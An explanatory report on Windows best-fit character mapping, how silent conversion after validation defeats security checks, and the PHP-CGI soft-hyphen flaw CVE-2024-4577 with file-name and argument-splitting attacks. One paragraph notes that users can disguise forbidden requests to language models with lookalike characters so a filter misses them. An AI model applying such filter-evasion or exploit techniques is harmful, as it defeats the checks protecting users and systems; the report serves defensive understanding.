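# Silent character conversion after a security check: Windows best-fit mapping, databases and language models

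## What it means for a program to convert text silently

On a Windows computer set up for Western European languages, one program can store the text √π⁷≤∞ and another can read it back as vp7=8. No error message appears, and neither program contains an instruction to change the text. *WorstFit* (Tsai and Splitline, 2025), a study from the security company DEVCORE, demonstrated this with an environment variable, a named piece of text that Windows passes to the programs it starts. One Windows function returned the original text, but an older version of the same function returned vp7=8.

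A silent conversion happens when a component changes the encoding of text without the programmer requesting it and without reporting what changed. Often this only garbles the text. It becomes a security problem when other code has already checked and approved the text, because the program then receives different characters from the ones that were approved.

### Characters, code points and encodings

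Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard used by nearly all current software, assigns each character a number called a code point, written as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits. The letter A is U+0041 and ∞ is U+221E. A character in this sense is a letter or sign, not the shape a font draws for it. Latin B and Greek capital beta look the same in most fonts but have separate code points. The Unicode Consortium's *Security Issues FAQ* explains that their lowercase forms are b and β, so a single number for both capitals would break ordinary text processing. Unicode therefore contains many lookalike characters. It also contains fullwidth characters, which are wide forms of ASCII letters and punctuation used in East Asian text.

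An encoding is a rule for writing characters as bytes. *Unicode Security* (Weber, 2009) dates one encoding, ASCII, to about 1963. ASCII uses seven bits, so it has 128 values, which cover the unaccented Latin letters, the digits, common punctuation and some control codes. Most of the punctuation with a special meaning in commands and database queries is ASCII, including the slash that separates folders and the quotation mark that encloses an argument.

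A byte has eight bits, one more than ASCII needs, and manufacturers used the spare bit for local alphabets. In Weber's example, a computer for the Israeli market could carry a modified ASCII with Hebrew letters. Windows organised these local character sets into code pages, including 1252 for Western Europe, 1251 for Cyrillic and 932 for Japanese. A code page that uses one byte per character has 256 entries. East Asian code pages use two bytes for some characters and hold several thousand. Because the same byte can stand for different characters in different code pages, a Japanese document opened on a Taiwanese computer used to appear as nonsense.

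UTF-8 and UTF-16 can each encode every Unicode character, so converting text from one to the other loses nothing. UTF-8 uses one to four bytes per character and keeps the ASCII values, so A is the single byte 41 (in hexadecimal) and ∞ is the three bytes E2 88 9E. UTF-16 uses two bytes for most characters and four for rarer ones such as emoji. In the byte order that Windows uses, A is 41 00 and ∞ is 1E 22.

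Windows keeps environment variables, file names and command lines in UTF-16. For programs that expect a code page it converts them, and this is the step that altered the five mathematical signs. In the slides for an earlier talk, Tsai and Huang (2024), in *WorstFit*, set out the change character by character:

| Stored character | Code point | Bytes in UTF-16 | Byte received | Character received |
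|---|---|---|---|---|
| √ | U+221A | 1A 22 | 76 | v |
| π | U+03C0 | C0 03 | 70 | p |
| ⁷ | U+2077 | 77 20 | 37 | 7 |
| ≤ | U+2264 | 64 22 | 3D | = |
| ∞ | U+221E | 1E 22 | 38 | 8 |

Code page 1252 contains none of the characters in the first column. Most of the replacements look similar to the originals (∞ is roughly an 8 on its side), although p seems to have been chosen for the sound of π.

### Why a small character set forces a choice

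Unicode 18.0 added 13,007 characters in September 2026, bringing the total to more than 172,000 (Linuxiac, *Unicode 18.0 Released with 13,007 New Characters*, 2026). A set of 256 characters lacks most of them. If the target set lacks a character, a converter can stop with an error, write a default character (usually a question mark), or write a substitute that resembles the original. Microsoft calls this last option best-fit mapping. For instance, code page 1252 lacks the Polish letter Ł. According to *10. Operating systems*, a chapter of an online guide to Unicode programming, Windows converts it to L by default and to a question mark if the programmer has switched best-fit mapping off. Some other systems drop characters they cannot handle.

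An error protects the text but interrupts the program, perhaps because of one letter in a customer's name. Default characters and substitutes let the program continue, but the conversion is lossy, meaning that nobody can recover the original from the output. Kaplan (2005), in *If the shoe [best-]fits*, points out that information disappears either way. Kaplan, a Microsoft specialist in text handling, still thought most substitutes "arguably better than nothing". For example, the Arabic code page 1256 has no Arabic digits, and the ASCII digits 0 to 9 serve a reader better than a row of question marks.

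That argument is reasonable for text that people will read, but weaker for text that a program will act on, because a substitute can be a valid value with a different meaning. Tsai and Huang opened their talk with an invented bank customer who changes a balance of $14.50 to ∞ and ends up with $8. A banking program would probably have rejected a question mark as a balance, but 8 is a valid balance.

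### The check, the consumer and the condition for safety

In this report, the check is the code that accepts, rejects or escapes text before passing it on. The consumer is the component that finally acts on the text, such as a database that runs a query. Suppose a website lets visitors name a file. Its check refuses any name containing a slash, to keep visitors out of other folders, and the consumer is the program that opens the file.

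Let D be the set of strings that would be dangerous if they reached the consumer, x the visitor's input, V the check, and f whatever conversion takes place between V and the consumer. When V accepts x, it has shown that

x ∉ D.

The consumer, however, receives f(x), so safety requires that

f(x) ∉ D.

If f changes nothing, the two statements are the same. If f does change characters, the first implies the second only when every string that f turns into a member of D was a member of D already. The inputs that f turns into a given output are the preimages of that output, and the preimages of the whole dangerous set are

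f⁻¹(D) = {x : f(x) ∈ D}.

A sound check has to reject f⁻¹(D), the set of all strings that the conversion f turns into dangerous strings. A check that rejects only D, the dangerous strings themselves, misses strings that are harmless as written but become dangerous after conversion.

For example, suppose the conversion table f has the three entries below and copies every other character unchanged, and D is the set of all strings that contain an ordinary slash.

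| Input character | Code point | Output of f | Does the check accept the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| / (ordinary slash) | U+002F | / | No |
| ／ (fullwidth slash) | U+FF0F | / | Yes |
| ∞ (infinity) | U+221E | 8 | Yes |

The conversion produces an ordinary slash from two characters, the ordinary slash itself and the fullwidth slash. The check refuses any string that contains the ordinary slash (U+002F), so it refuses `reports/2026` but accepts `reports／2026`, which the consumer then receives as `reports/2026`. The check also accepts `reports∞2026`, which the consumer receives as `reports82026`. This incorrect name may open the wrong file, but it does not lead into another folder.

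Longer strings can have more preimages because the counts for each character multiply. The digit 8 also has two preimages here, 8 and ∞, so the three-character string `8/8` has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Four of them contain an ordinary slash and fail the check. The other four, `8／8`, `∞／8`, `8／∞` and `∞／∞`, pass and reach the consumer as `8/8`.

The three ways of handling a missing character carry very different risks under the condition. A converter that stops with an error delivers only text whose characters are unchanged, so whatever V established about them remains true. A default character carries a small risk. If it is a question mark, it can do harm only where question marks are dangerous, as they may be in a file search, where ? stands for any character. Best-fit mapping carries the greatest risk because its substitutes range across the ASCII characters, which are the ones a check usually looks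 for.

Conversions between character sets are only one kind of f. Weber describes a web filter that blocks the word "script", which can introduce program code into a page, but allows "scrİpt" with a dotted capital İ. If the application then changes the input to lowercase, "scrİpt" becomes "script". Microsoft's *Code pages and security issues* gives the general rule that a conversion after validation can negate the validation. The article adds that this "seems to surprise people a lot when applied to code page transformations".

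The surprise may arise partly because the programmer often does not know that f exists. Silent conversion differs in this respect from two related problems. In double decoding, a program decodes a reversible escape twice, so %252F in a web address becomes %2F, which a check may accept, and then a slash. In requested normalization, the programmer has asked for the change and can place the check after it. Microsoft's *Security Considerations* recommends this order for NFKC, a standard Unicode normalization that turns a fullwidth spelling of `c:\windows` into the ordinary one.

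### Why a longer list of forbidden characters is a poor repair

In the toy example, refusing the fullwidth slash as well would fix the check, because the table is short and the programmer who wrote the check can see all of it. Real tables are much longer. The example table in Microsoft's *2.2.2.1.1 WCTABLE*, part of a specification of the format, has 698 entries.

The table also varies from one computer to another. Tsai and Splitline give the example of the yen sign, U+00A5, which becomes a backslash on the Japanese code page 932 and a Y on the Central European page 1250. Most other code pages leave it unchanged. A backslash separates folders on Windows, so the same input is dangerous on a Japanese system and harmless on a French one. Microsoft's *WideCharToMultiByte function (stringapiset.h)*, the reference page for one of the conversion functions, warns that the default code page can differ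 between computers on the same network and can change on a single computer. Someone writing a check may therefore have no way of knowing which conversion f will follow it.

Testing f(x) itself avoids the need to list preimages. Microsoft therefore advises developers to run security tests after all conversions, and to repeat them if a later component has to decode the data again. This is hard to do when the conversion happens inside the consumer, where the developer who wrote the check has no code. But Microsoft's general guidance, *Encoding and text conversion*, tells developers to work in Unicode and convert to an older encoding as late as possible, which tends to put the conversion after the checks. It also asks them to confirm that the target encoding supports every character. If it does, the late conversion is safe for this purpose, since no character changes into another.

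### Escaping has the same weakness

Many programs escape special characters instead of rejecting them, which means marking them so that the consumer treats them as ordinary text. A common method is to put a backslash before each quotation mark so that the mark does not end the quoted passage it appears in.

The escaping step, E, puts a backslash before each ordinary quotation mark, U+0022. If the input x contains a fullwidth quotation mark, U+FF02, E leaves it unchanged. A conversion f using code page 1252 then turns it into an ordinary quotation mark with no backslash before it, and the consumer reads it as the end of the passage. E guarantees only that E(x) is safe, but the consumer receives f(E(x)). If the conversion had come first, E would have escaped the resulting quotation mark, and the output, E(f(x)), would have been safe.

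A conversion can also undo an escape that E has made correctly. On a Japanese system, for example, E adds a backslash to the input `¥"` to produce `¥\"`. The conversion then changes the yen sign into a second backslash, giving `\\"`. Under the usual Windows rules, the first backslash now escapes the second, so the quotation mark can end the passage. This works without a lookalike of the quotation mark. Tsai and Splitline demonstrated the yen-sign method on a hypothetical program. They used the fullwidth quotation mark to add extra arguments to the command lines of real programs, such as the download tool wget.

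In all these cases the consumer receives a different string from the one the check approved, and an investigator who had both could point to the characters that changed. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply, is a less obvious case. Developers often place a filter in front of such a model to catch forbidden requests. A user can disguise a request with lookalike characters or misspellings, and the model may still answer as if the request had been in plain words. The model need not contain a conversion table or any step that replaces one string with another. The comparison with Windows depends on whether the model is still the same kind of consumer, with its own f and a set of preimages for every forbidden request.

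## How Windows replaces characters that a code page lacks

On Windows, the conversion f is a table lookup, and Microsoft has published the tables as text files, one for each code page. Under the naming rule in Microsoft's *2.2.2 Supported Codepage Data Files*, bestfit1252.txt holds the data for code page 1252 and bestfit950.txt the data for code page 950 (Traditional Chinese). In principle, anyone who knows which code page a program uses can work out what a string will become.

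### Two tables of unequal size

The file for a code page holds one table for each direction of conversion. Ewell (2012) explains in *cp1252 decoder implementation*, a message to the Unicode mailing list, that MBTABLE (multibyte) maps the code page to Unicode and WCTABLE (wide character) maps Unicode to the code page. A separate line, CPINFO, gives the default character, which for code page 1252 is byte 3F, the question mark.

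For a single-byte code page, MBTABLE always has 256 entries, as Kaplan (2005) notes in *If the shoe [best-]fits*. WCTABLE has more, since several Unicode characters can map to the same byte. In Microsoft's sample WCTABLE records, the ordinary letter a (U+0061) and the fullwidth ａ (U+FF41) both map to byte 0x61, which maps back only to the ordinary a.

Each record has two fields, the code point and the byte or bytes that replace it, and the conversion uses only these fields. The words "Best Fit Mapping" beside the fullwidth letter in the sample are a comment for human readers.

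### The lookup, step by step

Microsoft's pseudocode for converting UTF-16 text to a code page sets out the procedure. Leaving aside the steps that measure string lengths, it runs as follows:

1. Choose the code page. A Windows computer has two defaults, the ANSI code page for most programs and the OEM code page, mainly for the console (the text window in which users type commands). If the choice is UTF-8, a different algorithm takes over and no lookup takes place.
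2. Choose the default character. If the calling program has not supplied one, read it from the CPINFO line.
3. Open the WCTABLE section of the file for that code page.
4. Take the next 16-bit unit of the string and look for it in the first field of the table.
5. If no record matches, write the default character and return to step 4.
6. If a record matches, write its second field and return to step 4. A value below 256 becomes one byte. A larger value becomes two bytes, the first being the value divided by 256 and the second the remainder.

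For example, converting the string `5∞中` to code page 1252 produces `58?`. The digit 5 has a record that maps it to byte 35, which is also 5. The infinity sign has a record that maps it to byte 38, the digit 8. The Chinese character has no record, so the procedure writes byte 3F, a question mark. A reader can see from the question mark that something is missing, but has no reason to suspect that the 8 replaced another character.

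A double-byte code page can preserve the same infinity sign. Microsoft's sample for such a page maps U+221E to the hexadecimal value 8187. The bytes 81 and 87 together encode the page's own infinity sign.

None of the six steps checks whether the output character matches the input, so the procedure converts ∞ to 8 in the same way as it converts 8 to 8. Windows stores best-fit substitutes as ordinary records in the table, rather than applying them in a separate step after an exact match fails. Only a character with no record produces a question mark.

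The procedure also handles each 16-bit unit separately. An emoji takes two units in UTF-16, and the pseudocode does not support such pairs, so an emoji that the code page lacks should produce two default characters. In *The SQL Server Unicode problem*, a study from the security company Synacktiv, Zanni (2026) got two question marks for a single ghost emoji on code page 1252.

### Counting the substitutes

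The WCTABLE for code page 1252 has 698 records. The figure comes from an October 2006 exchange on an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) mailing list. In the message *Best fit*, Frank asked where the 698 mappings had come from. Frank's next message quotes a reply from Erik van der Poel, who traced them to Microsoft's implementation and had confirmed that it returned them. Microsoft's own example of a WCTABLE heading has the same number.

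If each of the 256 codes has one record that leads back to it exactly, the rest are substitutes:

698 − 256 = 442.

Nearly two thirds of the records therefore replace a character with a different one. Frank's message lists a few. Subscript nine becomes 9, the peseta sign becomes P, and the mathematical double-struck ℂ becomes C. The Costa Rican colón sign ₡ becomes ¢ and the lira sign ₤ becomes £, so not every substitute is an ASCII character.

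The 442 substitutes are unevenly distributed over the 256 codes, and a few characters matter far more than the rest, so the average of about 1.7 substitutes per code is of little use to someone writing a check. One of these characters is the less-than sign, which opens a tag in a web page. Zanni counts 22 characters that become a less-than sign under best-fit mapping, but only 2 under NFKC.

Zanni gives the figure of 22 for best-fit mapping as a whole, not for a particular code page, so the number on a given computer may be smaller. If all 22 substitutes worked on one code page, a string with two less-than signs could be written in 22 × 22 = 484 ways without the ordinary sign, compared with 2 × 2 = 4 under NFKC. Zanni nevertheless considers best-fit mapping less powerful than NFKC in one respect, because it can only produce characters that the code page contains and its results vary between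 code pages.

### One character on several code pages

The table below shows what the yen sign becomes on three code pages, then lists other characters that turn into punctuation with a special meaning. Most entries come from Tsai and Splitline. The entry for the set minus sign, a mathematical symbol, comes from Zanni's tests.

| Character | Code point | Code page | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¥ yen sign | U+00A5 | 932 (Japanese) | \ |
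| ¥ yen sign | U+00A5 | 1250 (Central European) | Y |
| ¥ yen sign | U+00A5 | 1252 (Western European) | ¥, unchanged |
| ₩ won sign | U+20A9 | 949 (Korean) | \ |
| ∖ set minus | U+2216 | 1252 | \ |
| ／ fullwidth slash | U+FF0F | most code pages | / |
| ＂ fullwidth quotation mark | U+FF02 | 874 (Thai) and 1250 to 1258 | " |
| soft hyphen | U+00AD | 932, 936 and 950 (Japanese and Chinese) | - |

A large code page can need substitutes for characters that a smaller one has. Code page 1252 has only 256 codes, but they include the yen sign and the soft hyphen (an invisible mark that shows where a word may break). Code page 932 has thousands of characters but lacks both. Code page 932 does have the fullwidth quotation mark, and only the small single-byte pages, which lack it, turn it into an ordinary one. A character is a risk on any code page that lacks it and has a substitute for it in its best-fit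 table.

Microsoft explains that Windows maps both the yen sign (U+00A5) and the backslash to one code on Japanese systems because their character sets have a yen symbol in the backslash's position. This is a better reason for the mapping than visual resemblance. Japanese users therefore see a yen sign between the folders in a file path. Microsoft advises against allowing U+00A5 in a string that might later become a file name on a disk with the older FAT file system.

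### Conversion without a request

Many Windows functions come in two versions. The wide version, whose name ends in W, takes and returns text in UTF-16, while the ANSI version, whose name ends in A, uses a code page. For example, a program can read an environment variable with `GetEnvironmentVariableW` or `GetEnvironmentVariableA`, and the two appear to work equally well for plain English text.

Windows stores the variable in UTF-16, so the wide function can return it unchanged. For the ANSI function, Windows first converts the text with an internal routine, `RtlUnicodeStringToAnsiString`. Some other ANSI functions use `WideCharToMultiByte`, which programmers can also call directly. In both cases, Windows applies best-fit mapping before the program receives the text.

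When a program passes text to an ANSI function, the function converts it to UTF-16 and forwards it to the wide version, as the Windows engineer Raymond Chen describes in Microsoft's *Studying the various locale mismatch scenarios in Windows clipboard text format synthesis* (2025). This conversion needs no lookalikes because it goes from a small character set to a large one. Windows substitutes lookalikes when a program reads text back from it.

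A programmer can trigger best-fit conversion without choosing an ANSI function. C's standard function for reading environment variables, `getenv`, looks the same in code for Windows and for other systems. On Windows, the C library implements it with ANSI functions, so `getenv` returns the best-fit version of the value. Tsai and Splitline list other C library functions that behave the same way, including `getcwd`, which returns the folder a program is working in.

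The conversion is least visible when it happens before the programmer's own code runs. In a C program, that code starts at a function named `main`, which receives the command-line arguments as a list of strings. Windows, however, passes a new program its whole command line as one UTF-16 string. The compiler therefore adds a start-up function, `mainCRTStartup`, which uses the C library to fetch the command line through an ANSI function, split it into arguments and pass them to `main`. Tsai and Splitline compiled a short program that only printed its arguments and one environment variable, and found best-fit substitutes in both, although its source code called no Windows functions.

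The order of these operations matters for security because the conversion happens before the splitting. When the start-up code looks for the ends of the arguments, a fullwidth quotation mark has already become an ordinary one.

Programs written for .NET, Microsoft's platform for languages such as C#, are similarly exposed. Weber's table of functions with best-fit behaviour includes .NET's general encoding class and `DllImport`, which .NET programs use to call ordinary Windows libraries. Both apply best-fit mapping unless the programmer overrides it. Microsoft separately warns against `Encoding.Default`, a .NET setting that selects the computer's code page with best-fit mapping.

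Windows also converts clipboard text when one program copies it as Unicode and another asks for it in a code page. Chen's Microsoft article describes a test whose result even a specialist predicted wrongly. Chen put the byte D0 on the clipboard of a US-English computer, labelled the text as Russian and requested it in the OEM code page. In code page 1252, that byte is the Icelandic letter Ð. The OEM page, 437, lacks Ð and has D as its best fit, so Chen expected byte 44, but the program received byte 90. A reader's comment suggests that Windows had followed the Russian label, since D0 is the letter Р in the Cyrillic page 1251 and the Russian OEM page encodes Р as 90.

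To predict f, a programmer therefore needs to know which table Windows will choose, as well as what the published tables contain.

### The flag that switches best-fit mapping off

A programmer who calls `WideCharToMultiByte` directly can prevent substitutions with the `WC_NO_BEST_FIT_CHARS` option. According to Microsoft, the function then converts each character to the code page and back to Unicode, and writes the default character if the result differs from the original.

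In terms of the two tables, let w(c) be the byte that WCTABLE gives for the character c, and m(b) the character that MBTABLE gives for the byte b. With the flag on, the function writes w(c) only if

m(w(c)) = c.

| Character | Code page | Byte, w(c) | Back in Unicode, m(w(c)) | Output with the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1252 | 38 | 8 | 8 |
| ∞ | 1252 | 38 | 8 | ? |
| ¥ | 1252 | A5 | ¥ | ¥ |
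| ¥ | 932 | 5C | \ | ? |

The 442 substitutes on code page 1252 all fail this test, because MBTABLE maps each byte to only one character. With the flag on, only the less-than sign itself converts to a less-than sign, and every Unicode character outside the page's 256 becomes a question mark. This is a sensible trade-off if the software that receives the output treats question marks as harmless.

`WC_NO_BEST_FIT_CHARS` can put question marks in ordinary text even when the code page contains the intended letter. *A few of the gotchas of WideCharToMultiByte* (Kaplan, 2005) gives the example of å written as two code points, a plain a followed by a combining ring. By default, Windows looks up the ring separately and replaces it with its best-fit substitute, the degree sign, which gives `a°`. With the flag, the output is `a?`. Code page 1252 contains å, but to get it the programmer has to set another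 flag, `WC_COMPOSITECHECK`, which tries to combine the two code points before the lookup.

Microsoft's documentation says to always use the `WC_NO_BEST_FIT_CHARS` flag with `WideCharToMultiByte` for strings that need validation, such as file names and user names. The flag is off by default, and the same page notes that the function runs faster with no flags set. The function can report whether it used a default character, but the documentation describes no equivalent report for best-fit substitutes. By default, a program therefore has no direct way to detect that the function replaced ∞ with 8.

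The flag is an argument of one function, so only programmers who call that function can set it. `GetEnvironmentVariableA` and `getenv` have no argument for it, and `main` receives strings that have already been converted. A programmer could avoid all three by calling the wide functions and, if a code page is unavoidable, converting the result with the flag on. But this requires knowing about the conversion, and a check inside `main` comes too late to recover the original text.

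The problem is harder for a programmer to fix when the check and the conversion are in different programs, such as a web application that does the check and a separate tool that it starts to open a file. The tool's start-up code does the conversion, and only the tool's developers can change that code.

### Why Microsoft preferred a substitute, and why the tables stay as they are

Microsoft's own staff have defended best-fit mapping with little enthusiasm, and Kaplan suggested "better than nothing fit" as a more accurate name. Kaplan's main argument was that a recognisable substitute serves a reader better than a question mark. That is easy to accept for Arabic digits or the peseta sign, but harder for some other entries in the same tables, such as those on code page 1250 (Central European) that turn both Å and Æ into A.

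The other reason is compatibility. Microsoft's *Understanding Encodings* says that older .NET applications rely on best-fit behaviour, but it advises most new ones to avoid it. It also says that the strategy varies between code pages and that Microsoft has not documented it in detail.

The fullest account of the tables comes from Shawn Steele, who worked on international text at Microsoft and joined the IETF discussion in 2006. *Windows-1252 Best Fit tables* (Steele, 2006) explains that Microsoft released the tables to remove uncertainty about what Windows did. The files were essentially raw copies from the Windows Vista source code, and some of their comments were inaccurate or out of date. Steele called the behaviour "pretty inconsistent, random, and sometimes funny", and found the mapping of infinity (∞) to 8 particularly odd. He wrote that the mappings might have missed obvious lookalikes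 or included unexpected ones "based on an individual whim".

This description weakens any attempt to protect a program by reasoning about which characters look alike. A developer who blocks everything that looks like a quotation mark is assuming that whoever wrote the table judged resemblance the same way, but they may have chosen differently.

Steele also stated that Microsoft had not updated the mappings and did not intend to. The company had learned from adding the euro sign that changes to a code page disrupt existing users. Steele's colleague Murray Sargent dates that addition to 1999. In the WCTABLE for code page 1252, the euro's record is out of numerical order, between subscript nine and the colón sign, possibly because it was added late.

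The position had not changed six years later. *cp1252 decoder implementation* (Golemon, 2012), a question to the Unicode mailing list about the 1252 table, quotes Steele as saying, "Our legacy code pages aren't going to change." Steele said any request for different behaviour would need a very strong justification, and people who needed new characters should use UTF-8 or UTF-16.

Microsoft's decision has some value for security, because characters added to Unicode since then do not get substitutes. But it also keeps every dangerous mapping already in the tables, including those that turn a lookalike into a slash or a quotation mark.

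### Warnings up to 2009

Microsoft's developer documentation already contained a warning about best-fit mapping when Kaplan quoted it in February 2005. The warning included the advice to switch the mapping off for strings that need validation, and the example of the infinity sign being converted to 8. Kaplan observed that the documentation offered little else on the subject.

Security researchers began discussing it soon afterwards. *Attacking Internationalized Software*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference (Stender, 2006), listed conversion from Unicode among current rather than historical attacks. At Black Hat Japan, Hasegawa (2008) described the yen-sign problem under the name "many-to-one conversion". In Hasegawa's example, validation accepts a path containing yen signs, and a later conversion turns them into backslashes, so the path leads out of the permitted folder.

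Hasegawa also showed that the text can come from a folder name as well as a web form. If the name contains yen signs, a program that reads it through ANSI functions receives a path to a different location. Like Microsoft, Hasegawa advised keeping strings in Unicode and not converting them after validation.

In a 2009 discussion on a security mailing list, Arian Evans of WhiteHat Security reported 44 sites from the previous year that were open to attacks with fullwidth characters, with roughly 200 vulnerable locations among them. It is unclear how many of these were due to best-fit mapping. In a reply, *Unicode Left/Right Pointing Double Angel Quotation Mark bypass?*, Weber (2009) pointed out that NFKC also turns the fullwidth less-than sign into the ordinary one. WhiteHat had also found sites that converted the quotation marks « and » into angle brackets. Neither Unicode normalization nor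 the published best-fit mappings explain that conversion, and Weber suspected that the applications had their own tables.

Weber described best-fit mapping as mostly a matter for software vendors, because the mappings are not part of the Unicode standard and each vendor can implement them differently. Weber added that the mappings are hard to notice because strings change as they pass between functions that use wide characters and functions that do not, and many developers are unaware of this.

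Weber's testing guide, published the following month, recommended avoiding best-fit mappings or, failing that, applying them before the security checks. Its table of affected functions covered .NET and `WideCharToMultiByte`, where a programmer can override the default, but not `getenv` or the start-up code that calls `main`, which offer no such option.

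## How converted characters change file paths, command lines and environment variables

The best-documented attack on best-fit mapping depends on the start-up code that Weber's 2009 table of affected functions left out. In 2024, researchers at DEVCORE found that one soft hyphen in a web address could let a stranger run code on Windows web servers that used a Chinese or Japanese code page (CVE-2024-4577).

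It affects PHP, a programming language for websites, when a web server runs PHP through the Common Gateway Interface (CGI). CGI is an old arrangement in which the server starts a separate program to answer a request and describes the request to it in environment variables. PHP's program for this is PHP-CGI.

### The soft hyphen in PHP-CGI

A web address can end in a question mark and a query string, as in `?page=3`. The Apache web server stores this string in the environment variable `QUERY_STRING`. According to a code comment in *Fix GHSA-3qgc-jrrr-25jv* (Ehrhardt, 2024), Apache also passes the string to the program's command line if it contains no equals sign. Until 2012, PHP-CGI treated such a string as an option if it began with a hyphen. One option displayed a script's source code instead of running the script, and attackers could use others to run their own code.

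PHP's developers fixed this flaw, CVE-2012-1823, by adding a check with four steps:

1. Read `QUERY_STRING`. If it contains an equals sign, stop, because Apache will not have copied it to the command line.
2. Decode the percent escapes that web addresses use for special characters, so that %2D becomes a hyphen.
3. Skip any spaces at the start.
4. If the next character is a hyphen, ignore all options on the command line.

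According to Tsai and Splitline, nobody broke this check for 12 years. They thought blocking a single character looked weak, so they used an automated test to try others and soon found that a soft hyphen (U+00AD) passed. They learned the reason afterwards, when they first came across the term "best fit". Code pages 932, 936 and 950 have no soft hyphen and turn it into an ordinary hyphen.

PHP-CGI receives two copies of the query string, and best-fit mapping changes only one of them.

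| Stage | Copy in `QUERY_STRING` | Copy on the command line |
|---|---|---|
| Apache supplies | the escape %AD | the soft hyphen, U+00AD |
| PHP-CGI turns this into | byte AD, by decoding the escape | byte 2D, through best-fit mapping |
| Result | no hyphen found, so options stay on | hyphen found, so an option begins |

The copy in `QUERY_STRING` contains only the ASCII characters `%AD`, so Windows has nothing to replace in it. The other copy contains the soft hyphen itself, which the start-up code converts before PHP's own code runs. The same program therefore checks the original text, x, but reads its options from the converted text, f(x).

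DEVCORE's *Security Alert* (2024) lists every PHP release for Windows before 8.1.29, 8.2.20 and 8.3.8 as vulnerable. PHP 8.0, 7 and 5 were also affected but received no official fix, because their support had ended. A server was exposed if it ran PHP through CGI, or if the PHP program was merely in a folder from which Apache runs CGI programs. XAMPP for Windows, which installs Apache and PHP together, put the PHP program in such a folder by default.

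An attacker needed only to control the query string and did not need an account on the server. DEVCORE confirmed that the attack worked on Japanese, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese systems. It could not rule out other ways of exploiting the flaw on English, Korean or Western European systems, because people run PHP in too many ways to test them all.

### Why PHP needed a second repair

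DEVCORE published an Apache rule for administrators who could not update immediately. It rejects any query string starting with %AD, which extends the list of forbidden characters to include one that Windows converts to a hyphen. DEVCORE warned that the rule was a temporary measure for the three confirmed languages only.

The official fix came out on 6 June 2024, a month after DEVCORE reported the flaw. It kept the 2012 check but added a conversion. If the first character of the decoded query string is outside ASCII, PHP converts it with `WideCharToMultiByte`, using the computer's ANSI code page. If the result is a hyphen, or if the conversion fails, PHP ignores the options. The check now tests the converted character, f(x), so nobody has to list the characters that each code page converts to a hyphen.

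This repair relies on PHP's own version of the conversion giving the same result as the one Windows applies to the command line. The vulnerability database GCVE (2024) records a case, CVE-2024-8926, in which an attacker could still pass options to PHP on computers with certain non-standard code page settings. The practical danger was small because, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-8926* (2024), someone would first have to edit the Windows registry so that the ANSI code page setting pointed to an OEM code page, which is unlikely on a real server.

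PHP's developers nevertheless gave up trying to reproduce the conversion. After a second fix, PHP-CGI on Windows ignores command-line options whenever Apache could have put the query string on the command line, regardless of the string's first character. Niels Dossche, who wrote the change, said working around Windows and Apache would mean "fighting that until eternity". A comment in the new code describes the Windows rules as "too difficult and dangerous to reliably emulate".

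The developers had hesitated to use this simpler rule because it can break existing programs. On Linux, scripts whose first line starts PHP-CGI with options would stop working. The developers therefore limited the change to Windows, where Dossche accepted some loss of compatibility as the only way to end this kind of flaw.

### How widely attackers used the flaw

Attackers began exploiting the flaw almost immediately. Recorded Future (2024) reports that researchers published scripts demonstrating the attack between 7 and 9 June 2024. In the same days, the Shadowserver Foundation recorded attempts on its honeypots, which are servers set up to attract and log attacks. The security company Imperva found that one group was using the flaw to deliver ransomware called TellYouThePass. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated exploitation as active and possible to automate, and the technical impact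 as total (GCVE, 2024).

The attacks continued after the fix was available. Cisco Talos described a campaign that began in January 2025 or earlier and mainly targeted organisations in Japan. Files in folders the attacker had left open to the internet on a control server suggested that the victims were in technology, telecommunications, entertainment, education and online retail. After breaking in through PHP, the attacker installed tools for remote control and tried to steal passwords. The attack script was publicly available, so the attacker did not need to understand best-fit mapping.

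GreyNoise, a company that runs honeypots in many countries, found that activity extended well beyond Japan. It counted attack attempts from 1,089 internet addresses in January 2025, with notable increases in the United States, Singapore and Japan, and a further coordinated rise in February. It also counted 79 available exploits for the flaw. On 12 March, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2025) warned of mass exploitation, although the agency knew of no Canadian victims. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Hypertext Preprocessor (PHP) Software* (2024), first published on 8 June, now links to reports of the wider attacks.

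In June 2026, two years after the fix, attackers tried CVE-2024-4577 more often than any other vulnerability on the security company F5's honeypots. F5 recorded 14,706 attacks that month, compared with 11,585 for the next most common vulnerability. It had seen little activity for most of 2025, but recorded 8,102 attacks that December and between 12,000 and 16,000 in each month afterwards. GreyNoise saw a different pattern in early 2025, perhaps because the two companies' honeypots are in different places and attract different scanners.

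However, honeypots count attempts, and an automated scanner may try the attack on any web server, including those that run Linux or an English version of Windows. The figures therefore show that attackers still consider the flaw worth trying, but not how many servers they have taken over. Reports of intrusions, such as those from Imperva and Cisco Talos, are better evidence of harm, but they cover only particular campaigns.

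### File names that turn into paths

After the PHP case, Tsai and Splitline looked for other places where Windows converts text for a program. They grouped the attacks they found into three classes, Filename Smuggling, Argument Splitting and Environment Variable Confusion. The evidence for these classes comes from their own demonstrations, not from records of criminal use. They also observed best-fit mapping in Active Directory, the Windows system for managing users and computers in an organisation, and expected to find it in functions that read the registry. They had no attack for either.

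Filename Smuggling uses characters that Windows allows in file names but that become folder separators when converted. Windows forbids the ordinary slash and backslash in names but allows the yen sign, the won sign and the fullwidth versions of both slashes.

Suppose an attacker creates a file named `..¥notes.txt` on a Japanese system. Windows treats the whole string as one file name. But a program that lists the folder with the ANSI function `FindFirstFileA` receives `..\notes.txt`, in which the two dots mean the folder one level up. If the program then opens that path, it opens a different `notes.txt`, outside the folder it was meant to read. Hasegawa showed in 2008 that a folder's name can mislead a program in the same way, for instance when the program gets the current folder through `GetCurrentDirectoryA`.

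An attacker can use the yen sign on Japanese systems and the won sign on Korean ones. On code page 874 (Thai) and code pages 1250 to 1258, which cover most European languages as well as Arabic, Hebrew and Vietnamese, the attacker can use the fullwidth slash or backslash.

In Japan, the yen sign shares the backslash's value under ISO 646, a seven-bit standard that let each country assign some values itself. A later standard, Latin-1, gave the yen sign a separate value, which Unicode kept. Tsai and Splitline explain the best-fit entry as Microsoft's way of treating the two yen signs as one character again. In their summary of affected languages, Chinese is the only group without a file-name attack.

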